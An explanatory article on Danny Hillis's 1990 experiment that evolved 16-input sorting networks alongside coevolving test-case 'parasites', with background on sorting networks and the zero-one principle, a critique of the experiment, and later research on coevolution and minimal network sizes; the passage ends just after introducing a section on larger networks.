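# Danny Hillis's coevolving parasites and sorting networks (1990)

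## Sorting networks, simulated evolution and the Connection Machine before 1990

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) described an experiment in which a parallel computer evolved sorting networks, fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps that put 16 numbers in order. Hillis also let the test cases evolve, rewarding those that exposed flaws in the networks, and the best network shrank from 65 steps to 61, one more than the best human design. Computer scientists remember the paper as an early case of a search that improved because its tests kept adapting to its candidates' weaknesses.

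### Comparators and networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts every possible input of a given length. Most sorting programs, by contrast, use the result of one comparison to choose the next. The values in a network sit on parallel lines, and each comparator compares the values on two lines and swaps them if the upper one is larger. Hillis calls this operation an exchange. A network's size is the number of comparators, and its depth is the number of parallel steps, since comparators that touch different lines can act at the same time.

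Such a plan never branches, which makes it easy to build as a circuit. Armstrong, Nelson and O'Connor looked into the idea around 1954 for early data-processing hardware, according to Jannis Harder's blog post *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021). Hillis also lists switching circuits and message routing inside computers as uses. In all these uses, a smaller network means less hardware or less work.

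For four inputs the smallest network has five comparators. If (1,2) stands for a comparator between lines 1 and 2, the network is (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4)(2,3), which is also what the general method in Goemans (2010), *Batcher's Algorithm*, produces for four lines. On the input 4 2 3 1 every comparator happens to make a swap:

| Comparator | Values it swaps | Lines 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (input) | | 4 2 3 1 |
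| (1,2) | 4 and 2 | 2 4 3 1 |
| (3,4) | 3 and 1 | 2 4 1 3 |
| (1,3) | 2 and 1 | 1 4 2 3 |
| (2,4) | 4 and 3 | 1 3 2 4 |
| (2,3) | 3 and 2 | 1 2 3 4 |

The size is 5, and the depth is 3 because the first two comparators can act at the same time and so can the next two. The chapter *Sorting Networks* in the algorithms textbook by Cormen, Leiserson and Rivest explains why these five comparators sort any input. After the first two comparators, the smallest value must be on line 1 or line 3, so (1,3) brings it to line 1. The largest must be on line 2 or line 4, so (2,4) brings it to line 4. Only the middle two values can still be in the wrong order, and (2,3) sorts them.

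Adding a comparator to a correct sorting network can stop it from sorting every input, even if the original comparators stay in the same order. For example, if a designer inserts an additional (2,3) after the first two comparators, the input 4 2 3 1 comes out as 2 1 4 3.

### The zero-one principle

A network of sixty comparators is too large to check by the kind of reasoning that works for five, so a designer has to test it. Sixteen different numbers can arrive in 16! orders, about 21 trillion. But by the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence, so 16 inputs need only 2^16 = 65,536 tests.

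The principle holds because a comparator only outputs the smaller and the larger of two values. If a function f never reverses an order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then applying f to two values and picking the smaller gives the same result as picking the smaller and then applying f. The same is true for the larger. Applying this to each comparator in turn shows that if the network turns input a into output b, it turns f(a) into f(b).

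Suppose that a network fails on some input and leaves a larger value above a smaller value u. Let f turn every value up to u into 0 and every value above u into 1. The network must then leave a 1 above a 0, so it also fails on a sequence of 0s and 1s. Harder gives an example with the faulty network (1,3)(2,4)(1,2)(3,4), which turns 4 1 3 2 into 1 3 2 4. Replacing 1 and 2 with 0, and 3 and 4 with 1, gives the input 1 0 1 0 and the output 0 1 0 1, which is still out of order.

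A 16-input sorting network must pass all 65,536 tests. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that a network allowed to fail even one of the 2^n cases can use far fewer comparators. A network that passes nearly all its tests may therefore be far from any network that passes them all, which matters for a search that scores networks by the share of tests they pass.

### The race for 16 inputs

Hillis picked 16 inputs for what he called its "long history of successive surprises". It began in 1962, when Bose and Nelson published a general method of building networks that needed 65 comparators for 16 inputs. By Hillis's account they conjectured that this was the best possible. (Harder describes a broader conjecture, that no method could beat theirs in how fast the count grows with the number of inputs.)

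Bose and Nelson's method splits the input in half, sorts each half separately and then merges the two sorted lists. Van Voorhis (1971) calls this strategy "divide-sort-merge" in *A Generalization of the Divide-Sort-Merge Strategy for Sorting Networks*. The total number of comparators depends on how many each merge needs. Bose and Nelson built each merge from three merges of half the size, so merging two lists of eight takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 comparators. Sorting each list of eight takes 19, so sorting all sixteen inputs takes 19 + 19 + 27 = 65.

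In 1964 Kenneth Batcher found a way to merge two sorted lists with fewer comparators. His network merges the odd-numbered positions of the two lists, separately merges the even-numbered positions, and finishes with a row of comparators between neighbours. Merging two lists of eight this way takes 9 + 9 + 7 = 25 comparators, which reduces the total for 16 inputs to 63. The earlier method and Batcher's both need 5 comparators for four inputs and 19 for eight, so 16 is the first power of two at which Batcher's needs fewer. Hillis credits Floyd and Knuth with finding the same network independently, and adds that many people again thought it the best possible. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62 comparators, and later that year Milton Green found one with 60.

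No one improved on Green's 60-comparator network for 16 inputs, or proved that 60 was the minimum. Floyd and Knuth had proved the minimum for up to eight inputs, and the seven-input case alone took 20 hours of computer time in 1966. Hillis listed Green's network as the best known in 1990, and Harder gave the same figure in 2021.

Hillis's paper contains a slip about Batcher's network. It gives the size as n log2 n − 1, which at n = 16 is 16 × 4 − 1 = 63. That is the right number from the wrong formula. Goemans sets out how the true count builds up. To sort n values, Batcher's method sorts each half and then merges the two. To merge two sorted lists of n/2 values, it carries out two merges of half that size and adds a last row of n/2 − 1 comparators. Two values need a single comparator. For n = 2^p the size of the whole network is therefore

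(p² − p + 4) · 2^(p−2) − 1

The two formulas agree only where p² − 5p + 4 = 0, which means at two inputs and at 16.

| Inputs | n log2 n − 1 | Batcher's network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 23 | 19 |
| 16 | 63 | 63 |
| 64 | 383 | 543 |
| 1,024 | 10,239 | 24,063 |

The right-hand column matches the counts that Lang lists for 4, 16, 64 and 1,024 inputs. The slip does not affect the experiment, which uses only 16 inputs. But it makes Batcher's method look more efficient than it is, since n log n is the growth rate of the theoretical lower limit for sorting by comparison, and Batcher's count grows faster by a further factor of log n.

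### Simulated evolution

On 16 lines a comparator can join any of 120 pairs, so there are more than 10^124 sequences of 60 comparators, too many for any computer to check. Wolfram guesses that the smallest networks typically have no obvious regularity. If he is right, recursive methods like Batcher's will not produce them. The remaining option is a search that examines a tiny part of the space and uses the results to decide where to look next.

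A genetic algorithm is one such search, modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random, each written as a string of symbols. The program gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, and removes the low scorers, a step called selection. It then pairs up the survivors and produces offspring by crossover, which joins the first part of one parent's string to the last part of the other's, and by mutation, which changes occasional symbols at random. The offspring make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

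When simulated evolution fails, it is usually because it gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though better ones exist. In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell describes fitness as a landscape where a search that only climbs stops at the top of the nearest hill. A large population starts on many hills, but selection soon fills it with relatives of the current fittest individual. Hillis had seen this happen in a simulated population of 16,384 on an artificial problem. His 1988 draft *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis* reports that average fitness barely changed for long periods and then rose in short bursts.

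Mitchell recounts a 1987 experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Axelrod first scored a population of 20 strategies against eight fixed opponents written by people. In 40 runs of 50 generations, evolution often produced strategies that beat Tit for Tat, a human entry that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They exploited particular weaknesses in several of the eight opponents, so their high fitness scores gave no reason to expect them to do well against other opponents.

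Axelrod then had the evolving strategies play one another, so the standard for success changed with the population. Uncooperative strategies spread at first, but after 10 to 20 generations strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection displaced them. The idea of letting the opposition evolve was therefore already in circulation before Hillis's paper, but Axelrod's players all belonged to one population and were all selected for a high score in the game.

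### Thinking Machines and the CM-1

Much of the work in a genetic algorithm is scoring candidates, which is easy to split among many processors because one candidate's score on a given set of tests does not depend on any other candidate's. Hillis had a computer with many processors, the Connection Machine. In *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine*, a memoir in *Physics Today*, Hillis recalls telling Feynman over lunch in the spring of 1983 that he planned to start a company to build a computer with a million processors. Hillis was then a graduate student at MIT. Feynman called it "the dopiest idea I ever heard" and agreed to spend the summer working at the company, which became Thinking Machines Corporation. The company cut the plan to about 64,000 processors, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the prototype, and the machine ran its first program in April 1985.

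Hillis argued for the design in his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985). An ordinary computer separates its processor from its memory, and because most of the silicon is memory, Hillis estimated that about 97 percent of the silicon sat idle at any moment. He proposed merging processor and memory. The prototype, the CM-1, had 65,536 cells, each with a one-bit processor and 4,096 bits of memory. A conventional host computer directed the cells, which all received the same instructions and applied them to their own data. A network let any cell send messages to any other. Hillis recommended giving each item of data its own processor, for instance one per pixel of an image or one per transistor of a simulated circuit.

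Simulated evolution fits this pattern with one processor per individual. Every member of the population goes through the same scoring, crossover and mutation, so a single stream of instructions serves them all. The genomes are small too. Hillis's sorting networks needed 30 strings of 32 bits, or 960 bits each, which fits easily into one CM-1 cell. He reported typical speeds of 100 to 1,000 generations a minute, with populations of between 512 and about a million. (Mitchell names the machine in the 1990 experiment as the CM-2, the successor model of 1987. Hillis's paper gives only the number of processors, which was the same in both.)

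Even so, running 65,536 networks through all 65,536 zero-one tests takes about 4.3 billion sorts per generation. Scoring them with less computation requires using only a sample of the tests, and the choice of sample then matters a good deal.

### Hamilton's parasites

Hillis's idea of letting the tests evolve drew on the work of the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton, who had been studying since the 1970s why sexual reproduction exists. A female that reproduces without a mate passes on all her genes to each offspring, while a sexual one passes on half, so asexual lines should take over, other things being equal.

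Hamilton's answer was parasites, which breed faster than their hosts and adapt to whatever host type is most common, since it gives them the most opportunities. The common type then declines, rarer types that the parasites cannot yet exploit increase, and eventually the parasites adapt to those as well. No host type stays best for long, so the host population keeps its genetic variety. Sex is an advantage under these conditions because it reshuffles genes into combinations that the parasites have not met.

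Hillis discusses the theory in one sentence, crediting Hamilton with showing, through computer simulation as well as mathematical and biological arguments, that this kind of coevolution can generate genetic diversity. He cites five of Hamilton's publications from 1975 to 1988, including *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite* and *Pathogens as causes of genetic diversity in their host populations*, and thanks Hamilton in the acknowledgements for discussions and comments.

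## The experiment of 1990

### Networks as genomes

Hillis saw that a program could look for a small sorting network either by searching working networks for a short one or by searching short sequences of comparators for one that works. He chose to search short sequences, because almost any random change to a working network breaks it. But it may be easier to trim a correct network that is slightly too long than to repair a short faulty one, so he wanted the program to be able to reach short networks by way of longer ones.

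He got this flexibility by giving each individual its chromosomes in pairs, as in most animals, where most genetic algorithms use single ones. A network's genome had 15 pairs. Each chromosome was a string of 32 bits, which the program read as eight numbers from 0 to 15, and so as four comparators, since two numbers name two lines. To build the network, the program went through each pair of chromosomes position by position. Where the two chromosomes had the same comparator, the network got it once. Where they differed, the network got both. Mitchell gives an example of one pair, which produces six comparators:

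| Position | First chromosome | Second chromosome | Comparators in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11,5) | (11,5) | (11,5) |
| 2 | (7,9) | (2,7) | (7,9) (2,7) |
| 3 | (14,4) | (3,12) | (14,4) (3,12) |
| 4 | (10,9) | (10,9) | (10,9) |

The genome has 60 positions, so a network had between 60 and 120 comparators, with 60 if every pair agreed everywhere. Hillis chose 60 as the minimum to match Green's network. The program could therefore beat the human record only if some of the 60 comparators did nothing (for example, because both numbers named the same line) and could be deleted afterwards.

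Most of the smallest known networks for 16 inputs begin with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis put these into the first eight chromosome pairs of every individual, identical in both copies, and filled the other seven pairs at random. Two random comparators are identical only once in 256 times, so the random pairs typically added 56 comparators, for a total of 88 in a starting network. Mutation could still change the first 32, although later accounts sometimes describe them as fixed. Hillis wrote only that he initialized the population with them.

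*Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* (Sergeev, 2018) shows that Green's network also begins with this opening. The network then needs only 28 more comparators to finish the sort. There are about 10^58 sequences of 28 comparators, compared with more than 10^124 sequences of 60. Hillis's program came within one comparator of Green's network, but people had already supplied about half of the comparators.

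### Evolution against random tests

In the version without parasites, a network's fitness was the percentage of a random sample of test inputs that it sorted correctly. Each generation, the program removed the lower-scoring half of the population. It cut every chromosome pair in each survivor at a random point and joined the front of one chromosome to the back of the other, which produced a single set of 15 chromosomes. It then mutated about one site in a thousand. Two parents each contributed one set, so their offspring again had 15 pairs.

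The networks occupied a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrapped around, and each network mated with another nearby. The offspring took their parents' places, so related networks stayed close together. In Hillis's experience this worked better than random mating, because it let the population split into groups that bred mostly among themselves. Mitchell explains that Hillis hoped different types of network would arise in different places.

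The networks became shorter because of how chromosomes passed from parent to offspring, although the score did not reward short networks. If an essential comparator is on only one chromosome of a pair, the cut can leave it out of what the parent passes on, and the offspring may then fail to sort. If both chromosomes have it, every offspring inherits it. Selection therefore favoured individuals whose chromosomes agreed at the essential positions, and each agreement made the network one comparator shorter.

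Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. Usually one good network, or a few equally good ones, appeared early, and their descendants took over. When there were several, each took over its own area of the grid, and crosses along the borders produced offspring that sorted badly. Progress usually stopped after that. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number that Bose and Nelson's method had needed in 1962.

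Hillis gives this result as 65 in both the text and the table of the 1990 paper. Mitchell, who cites that paper together with its 1992 reprint in *Artificial Life II*, also gives 65. Some later papers give 64.

Hillis thought that local optima and easy tests were holding back the evolution of better networks. After the first few generations, almost all viable networks sorted almost all of the tests correctly, so the tests no longer distinguished better networks from worse ones. He could not pick harder tests in advance, because which tests were informative depended on which flawed networks happened to evolve, and these differed from one area of the grid to another.

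### Test cases that evolve

Hillis tried varying the tests over time, varying them across the grid, and letting them evolve. He described only the evolving tests in detail, because they had given "the most interesting results".

In this version, a second population, the parasites, lived on the same grid as the networks, which Hillis called hosts. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. The program scored each host on the tests of the parasite at the same grid point, and scored the parasite by how many of those tests the host failed. The parasites went through the same cycle of selection, recombination and mutation as the hosts, so tests that exposed flaws became more common. *Coevolution* (Ray, 1996) describes a test list's score as the number of networks that failed to sort it, but in Hillis's program each parasite faced only one host at a time.

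The best network that evolved with parasites had 61 comparators. If Hillis counted every comparator that the genome produced, its chromosomes disagreed at only one of the 60 positions, while those of the earlier 65-comparator network disagreed at five. Sergeev describes an earlier 61-comparator network, found by Van Voorhis in about 1970, that takes nine parallel steps, one fewer than Green's. Hillis was trying to reduce only the number of comparators, and he does not report how many steps his network takes.

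Hillis gave two explanations for the improvement. The first was that parasites keep the hosts varied, an idea close to Hamilton's theory of sex. When a flawed design spreads, tests that expose its flaw earn high scores and spread too, which turns the flaw into a handicap. He described "successive waves of epidemic and immunity". Runs with a fixed standard of fitness tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no sign of this after tens of thousands.

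Hillis's other explanation was that testing took less computing time. The tests that survive are mostly ones that reveal weaknesses, so each host needs only a few of them per generation, and the program can run for more generations in the same time.

### A worked example

The four-input network (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4)(2,3) shows how a parasite changes a network's score. Without its last comparator, the network fails to sort four of the 16 binary inputs (0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010) and outputs 0101 for each. It then scores 75 percent on average on random tests, but zero against a parasite made up of only those four inputs.

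Suppose that another network lacks (2,4) instead. It fails on 0100, 1000 and 1100.

| Network | Average score on random tests | Score against the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Without (2,3) | 75% | 0% |
| Without (2,4) | 81% | 100% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% |

If most hosts lack (2,3), parasites like this one spread, and a host with the rarer flaw does much better than its neighbours. If its descendants then become common, parasites carrying the inputs 0100, 1000 and 1100 spread instead. Hillis thought this cycle kept the population from settling. It also means a perfect score against the current parasite does not prove a network correct.

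A 16-line network that fails only one of the 65,536 binary inputs nearly always gets the same score as a correct network on random tests, because only about one in 4,400 samples of 15 tests includes that input. A parasite that contains the input reduces the score to 14 out of 15. If most other hosts pass all their tests, that score puts the network in the half that the program removes.

Some parasite probably holds the input. Hillis does not specify whether the test cases were sequences of 0s and 1s, but if they were, 65,536 parasites with 15 random tests each would hold every possible input about 15 times. Random tests across the whole population would include the input just as often. But a parasite that catches a host leaves offspring nearby with the same test, so more hosts face it in the next generation, whereas a random sample has no effect on the next one.

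### Weaknesses of the comparison

Hillis wrote that runs with parasites gave "consistently better and faster results", but he did not say how many runs of each kind he made, and he gave no averages or statistical tests. The figures 65 and 61 are each the best result from those runs. The best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few, even if the method is the same. Hillis called the results preliminary.

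In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, Casas (2015) praised Hillis's idea as valid and novel but criticized the reporting. Hillis's paper has no separate results section, and Casas expected tables and graphs comparing different settings of the algorithm. Casas wrote that Hillis's assessments appear "rather intuitive and loose".

The runs also differed in length. Those without parasites lasted up to 5,000 generations, and at least some with parasites lasted tens of thousands. Hillis reported that the runs without parasites had usually stopped improving long before they ended, which partly answers this objection. He could also argue that one benefit of the method is that its generations take less computing time, so a fair comparison would give both versions the same computing time rather than the same number of generations. But readers cannot make that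 comparison, because he doesn't give computing times for either version or the number of random tests used on each network without parasites.

A bigger gap is the lack of results for the two simpler remedies, changing the tests over time and changing them over the grid. Either might have kept the population changing by making success on earlier tests less useful. If one of them had also produced a network with 61 comparators, the benefit would have come from the variety of the tests, and they would not have needed to evolve to exploit weaknesses. If both had stalled near 65, the case for parasites would be much stronger. We cannot tell which of these happened from Hillis's remark that the evolving tests were the most interesting.

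It is unclear whether the tests changed over time in the original version. Mitchell writes that the program drew a new random sample every generation. Hillis mentions only "a random sample of test cases" and lists changing the tests over time as a later improvement, which suggests that the sample may at first have stayed the same. A fixed sample would be a weak baseline, because networks could adapt to those particular tests and still fail on many others.

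Mitchell found the results a convincing example of what biological inspiration can do, but cautioned that nobody had established the method's usefulness beyond Hillis's own work. Other researchers later ran controlled comparisons.

### How the opening affects the cost of testing

The amount of testing the parasites saved depends on how many tests a thorough check would have required. A calculation not in Hillis's paper suggests that the opening he supplied would have reduced that number from 65,536 to 151.

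Hillis does not list the 32 comparators of the opening. Sergeev describes an opening that efficient 16-input networks share, and it also has 32 comparators, in four layers of eight, so it is almost certainly the same one. If the lines are numbered 0 to 15 in binary, each layer compares lines whose numbers differ in one particular digit. Afterwards the smallest value is on the top line, the largest is on the bottom line, and many of the values in between are partly in order.

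On four lines, the same construction gives (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4), the faulty network from the example above. It turns the 16 binary inputs into six different outputs, of which only 0101 is unsorted. *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) lists these six outputs and reports that there are 20 for eight lines.

For 16 lines the number is 168. The last layer of the opening compares each line in the upper half with the matching line in the lower half. After this layer, each half has one of the 20 patterns possible on eight lines, and the upper half never has a 1 where the lower half has a 0. Of the 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of patterns, 168 meet this condition.

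Of the 168 patterns, 17 are already sorted, one for each possible number of 1s from 0 to 16. Later comparators leave these unchanged, as long as each comparator puts the smaller value on the upper line. To fully check a network that begins with this opening, a program therefore needs to run only the other 151 patterns through the remaining comparators. That is about 8 to 15 times as many tests as a parasite held, but each test skips the opening, which is about half of a finished network. Hillis could have given every network an exact score with moderately more computation. The parasites saved a lot of work compared with running all 65,536 tests, but much less compared with running these 151.

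The opening also makes flaws somewhat easier to find with random tests. Inputs that the opening turns into the same pattern must all succeed or all fail, and every unsorted pattern comes from at least four inputs. A faulty network that keeps the opening intact therefore fails on at least four of the 65,536 inputs, so 15 random tests have at least about a 1 in 1,100 chance of catching it. Testing all 151 unsorted patterns would always catch it.

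To use this shortcut, Hillis would have had to protect the opening from mutation, because the count of 168 no longer holds once the opening changes. If a site is one of the 4-bit numbers in the genome, roughly one offspring in eight had a new mutation in the opening. Exact scores would not have stopped one design from taking over the population, so the calculation weakens his argument about the amount of computation but not his argument about variety.

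## Later tests of the method and of the record, 1991 to 2026

### Evolving tests against random tests

Hillis never reported how networks performed against tests that changed every generation without evolving. Pagie and Hogeweg made this kind of comparison in 1997, but on the problem of finding a formula that matches a target function. Williams repeated and extended their comparison in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (2004), a master's thesis that Mitchell supervised.

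The target was 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴), which is close to 0 near the centre of the plane and close to 2 in the corners. The hosts were formulas built from x, y, constants and the four arithmetic operations. The tests were the 676 points (x, y) on a 26 by 26 grid. A run succeeded if within 500 generations it produced a formula that came within 0.01 of the target at every point and then stayed in the population for 50 generations.

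As in Hillis's experiment, hosts and parasites shared a grid, here with 2,500 of each. Each parasite was a single point, and its score was the error that the host in its cell made at that point. A host's score was its average error on nine parasites, the one in its cell and the eight around it. Williams compared this method with four others, running each 50 times.

| Method | Tests for each host per generation | Successful runs |
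|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | 9 nearby parasites | 39 (78%) |
| Coevolution with shared tests | all 2,500 parasites | 26 (52%) |
| Random tests | 9 new random points | 7 (14%) |
| Resource sharing | all 676 points, with the credit for each split among the hosts that solve it | 6 (12%) |
| Complete evaluation | all 676 points | 0 |

Complete evaluation, which is ordinary simulated evolution, used every test and never succeeded. Testing on nine random points did somewhat better. Pagie and Hogeweg had suggested that testing on only a few points lets a formula improve in one place while it is still bad in another. In their own experiment, this seemed to explain most of coevolution's benefit, because random tests succeeded in 7 of 20 runs and coevolution in 9 of 20.

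Williams's larger sample does not support that reading. Coevolution did better for him than for Pagie and Hogeweg because he scattered the first parasites at random, whereas they had put them all on one point. When he copied their starting position, his success rate was about the same as theirs. But he could not explain why random tests did so much worse in his runs than in theirs (14 percent against 35), even after going through the algorithm with Pagie.

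Resource sharing rewards hosts for solving points that few others solve, so it keeps the population varied. Williams measured variety by which points each host got right and found that it stayed high under resource sharing, but only 12 percent of the runs succeeded. Variety alone therefore helped little, so Hillis's idea that parasites help by keeping the hosts varied seems incomplete. Williams also saw something like Hillis's epidemics. When one type of host began to take over, the parasites moved to the points it got wrong, and that type became less common.

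Both methods with evolving tests did far better than the other three. Williams credits the difference between those two, 78 percent against 52, to the grid, which lets parasites adapt to the weaknesses of the hosts around them. His comparison does not fully isolate that effect, because hosts in the shared version also faced 2,500 tests instead of nine.

### Tests that deceive

Two years before Williams's thesis, Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, had found an even larger difference on another task. Their hosts were rules for updating a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, the rule sets each cell's new value based on the current values of that cell and its three neighbours on either side. Within 320 steps, the rule should turn the whole ring to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s otherwise. This is hard because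 each new value depends on only seven of the 149 cells.

The experiment tested each rule on nine starting strings per generation. In one version the strings evolved, and in the other they came fresh from a random generator. The two versions were otherwise the same. The coevolving version found a high-quality rule in 86 of its 100 runs, and the version with random strings did so in two of its 100.

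With random strings, evolution nearly always stopped at rules that look for a long block of identical cells and expand it. Such rules are often right, since a long block of 1s is more likely in a string with many 1s. When the strings evolved too, strings of mostly 0s acquired a block of 1s, and the rules that relied on blocks got them wrong. To find out how much these misleading blocks mattered, Pagie and Mitchell let only the proportion of 1s evolve and filled in each string at random. The number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23.

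However, the rules from those 23 runs were better. On random strings, most of them close to an even split, the best high-quality rule in a run was right 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 76 percent under full coevolution. Pagie and Mitchell's explanation is that evolved strings are untypical, so rules that adapt to them lose some generality, which researchers call overspecialisation.

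Overspecialisation is less of a risk with sorting networks, because 65,536 tests are enough to show whether a 16-input network is correct. The ring has 2^149 possible starting strings, which is too many to check, and no rule of this type can be correct for rings of every length.

### Cycling and disengagement

Earlier attempts to coevolve rules and strings had often fallen into a cycle. A rule that turns every ring to 1s beats any string with a majority of 1s, so strings with a majority of 0s spread. Rules that turn every ring to 0s then spread, strings with a majority of 1s come back, and the cycle repeats, with both sides adapting but neither improving. In 1997 Paredis ended the cycle by going back to random strings.

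Pagie and Hogeweg later found that their model produced good rules when individuals stayed in place on the grid, but cycled when they kept mixing the individuals across it. Williams saw a milder form of cycling in his version with shared tests, where parasites kept returning to points that the hosts could no longer solve. Hillis's grid may have protected his runs from cycling too. Sorting networks have a further advantage, since a correct network passes every test and no parasite can drive it out.

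Disengagement occurs when one side always wins. If every parasite defeats every host, all the hosts get the same score, and so do all the parasites. Selection then can't favor any individual over another, and both populations drift. This can easily happen at the start of a run, since difficult lists are much easier to produce than good sorting networks.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed milder parasites as a remedy. A cold spreads by contact between people, so it does better if its host stays active and sociable. Hillis rewarded a parasite for every test its host failed, which Cartlidge and Bullock call maximum virulence. Their moderate parasites were fittest when hosts succeeded 25 percent of the time, and less fit when hosts did better or worse.

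They first tried this in a simple game that favoured the parasites. Each host was a string of 100 bits. Each parasite had two such strings and scored a 1 at each position where either string had one. The player with more 1s won. With random bits, a host scores 50 on average and a parasite scores 75. In a typical run with maximum virulence, the two populations disengaged after about 75 generations and did not re-engage until about generation 450. With moderate virulence, they stayed engaged. When the parasites had three strings each, the populations disengaged almost immediately and permanently under maximum virulence, but stayed engaged in every run with moderate virulence.

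### Milder parasites for sorting networks

Cartlidge and Bullock then turned to networks for 13 inputs with exactly 45 comparators, the size of the best known network. Each parasite held 40 unsorted lists of 13 numbers, and each host faced one parasite. A host's fitness depended on how many of the 40 lists it sorted completely. They did not use crossover. Mutation replaced each line number in a host with a random one 2 percent of the time and swapped elements within a parasite's lists at a rate of 5 percent per position.

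They compared maximum and moderate virulence with 25, 50 and 100 individuals in each population, and ran each combination 30 times. All runs had the same amount of computing time, so larger populations went through fewer generations. To measure progress, they tested the best network of each generation on every possible input, using the zero-one principle.

Moderate parasites led to clearly better networks in populations of 25, but the advantage shrank at 50 and again at 100. This fits the disengagement explanation, since in a smaller population all of one side are more likely to beat all of the other by chance. Networks for eight inputs showed the same pattern, with smaller differences because both methods did well. But Cartlidge and Bullock did not measure disengagement in the sorting runs, and they called the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

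Hillis's populations were more than 600 times larger than the largest of these. If the trend continues to that size, milder parasites would have helped him little. The experiment also doesn't show whether parasites are better than random tests for evolving sorting networks, because both versions used parasites.

Pagie and Mitchell also restrained their parasites, but in a different way. A string scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly. If the rule got it wrong, the string scored higher the further it was from an even split of 0s and 1s, so selection favoured strings that should have been easy to classify. Pagie and Mitchell's 86 percent result therefore does not show what parasites rewarded only for causing failures, like Hillis's, would have achieved.

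In 2024 Garbus and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for contests between hosts and parasites by estimating the outcomes from how relatives of each had done against each other. The contests included ones with 16-input sorting networks.

### Smaller networks by other means

In 1995 Hugues Juillé found a 13-input network with 45 comparators, one fewer than the previous record. He also matched Green's 60 comparators for 16 inputs and, unlike Hillis, supplied none of them in advance. Juillé's program built up competing candidate networks one comparator at a time. No tests evolved, so his record is not evidence for Hillis's parasites, although Cartlidge and Bullock describe his method as coevolutionary and his paper's title includes the phrase "incremental co-evolution". Choi and Moon later reached 60 comparators too, using a genetic algorithm that started from the same opening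 as Hillis.

In 2013, Valsalam and Miikkulainen used the symmetries of the sorting network problem to divide it into a series of easier goals. Turning a sorting network upside down, for instance, gives another sorting network. They then improved the results with an evolutionary algorithm that learned which comparators tend to occur in small networks.

Dobbelaere keeps a table of the records, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, and has improved many of them with an evolutionary program called SorterHunter.

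| Inputs | Valsalam and Miikkulainen | Smallest in Dobbelaere's table |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71 | 71 |
| 18 | 78 | 77 |
| 19 | 86 | 85 |
| 20 | 92 | 91 |
| 21 | 102 | 99 |
| 22 | 108 | 106 |

For 16 inputs, SorterHunter also found a network with 60 comparators. Dobbelaere points out that its last three layers are identical to those in Green's network. However, its first three layers connect all 16 lines with one another, while Green's first three connect them only within two separate groups of eight. A 60-comparator network therefore does not have to start with the opening Hillis used.

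Bundala and Závodný proved in 2014 that a sorting network for 16 inputs needs at least nine parallel steps. Van Voorhis's network of 61 comparators takes nine, and no known nine-step network uses fewer comparators.

### How far 60 is from the minimum

No number of searches that stop at 60 comparators can prove that 59 is impossible. Most of what is known about the minimum rests on an argument that Van Voorhis published in 1972. The smallest value can start on any of the n lines and must end up on the top one. Its possible routes merge two at a time, so at least one must pass through log₂ n comparators, rounded up, or more. If the smallest value starts on that route, deleting the route and its comparators leaves a network that must sort the other n − 1 values. A network for n inputs therefore needs at least log₂ n more comparators, rounded up, than a network for n − 1. For 13 to 16 inputs,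 that means at least four more each time, so any proof of an exact size also raises the lower bounds for larger networks.

Codish, Cruz-Filipe, Frank and Schneider-Kamp proved in 2014 that nine inputs need 25 comparators and ten need 29. Their program built networks one comparator at a time and discarded any that could not do better than one it had kept. The compressed log for nine inputs takes up 747 megabytes, according to the project's web page, *Optimal size*. The four also wrote a formally verified program to check the log.

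By 2020 Harder had proved that 11 inputs need 35 comparators and 12 need 39, so the best known networks for those sizes could not be made smaller. He generalized Van Voorhis's argument so that a computer could apply it step by step, and he also had the result checked by a formally verified program. The calculation for 12 inputs reached the limits of the computer's memory, according to the open-problems page *Optimal sorting networks*. In April 2025 Dobbelaere again raised the lower bounds for larger networks, following a suggestion by Jelmer Firet that also draws on Van Voorhis's paper.

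| | 13 inputs | 14 inputs | 15 inputs | 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound before 2014 | 39 | 43 | 47 | 51 |
| After the proofs for 9 and 10 inputs | 41 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| After Harder's proofs for 11 and 12 | 43 | 47 | 51 | 55 |
| Since April 2025 | 44 | 48 | 53 | 57 |
| Smallest known network | 45 | 51 | 56 | 60 |

The minimum for 16 inputs is thus between 57 and 60 comparators, so Hillis's network of 61 is one to four comparators too large. OEIS's *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network* records a conjecture that the smallest known networks for 13 to 16 inputs are the best possible. The 13-input case was still open in August 2026, and no proof or smaller network for 13 to 16 inputs seems to have appeared by early December.

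### An AI agent's attempt on 31 inputs

Larger networks leave more room for improvement. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (Wang, 2025) reduced the best known depth for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 to 13. Wang combined the first layers of good networks for 16 and 12 inputs, added comparators one at a time, and used a program that solves logic problems to find the last layers.

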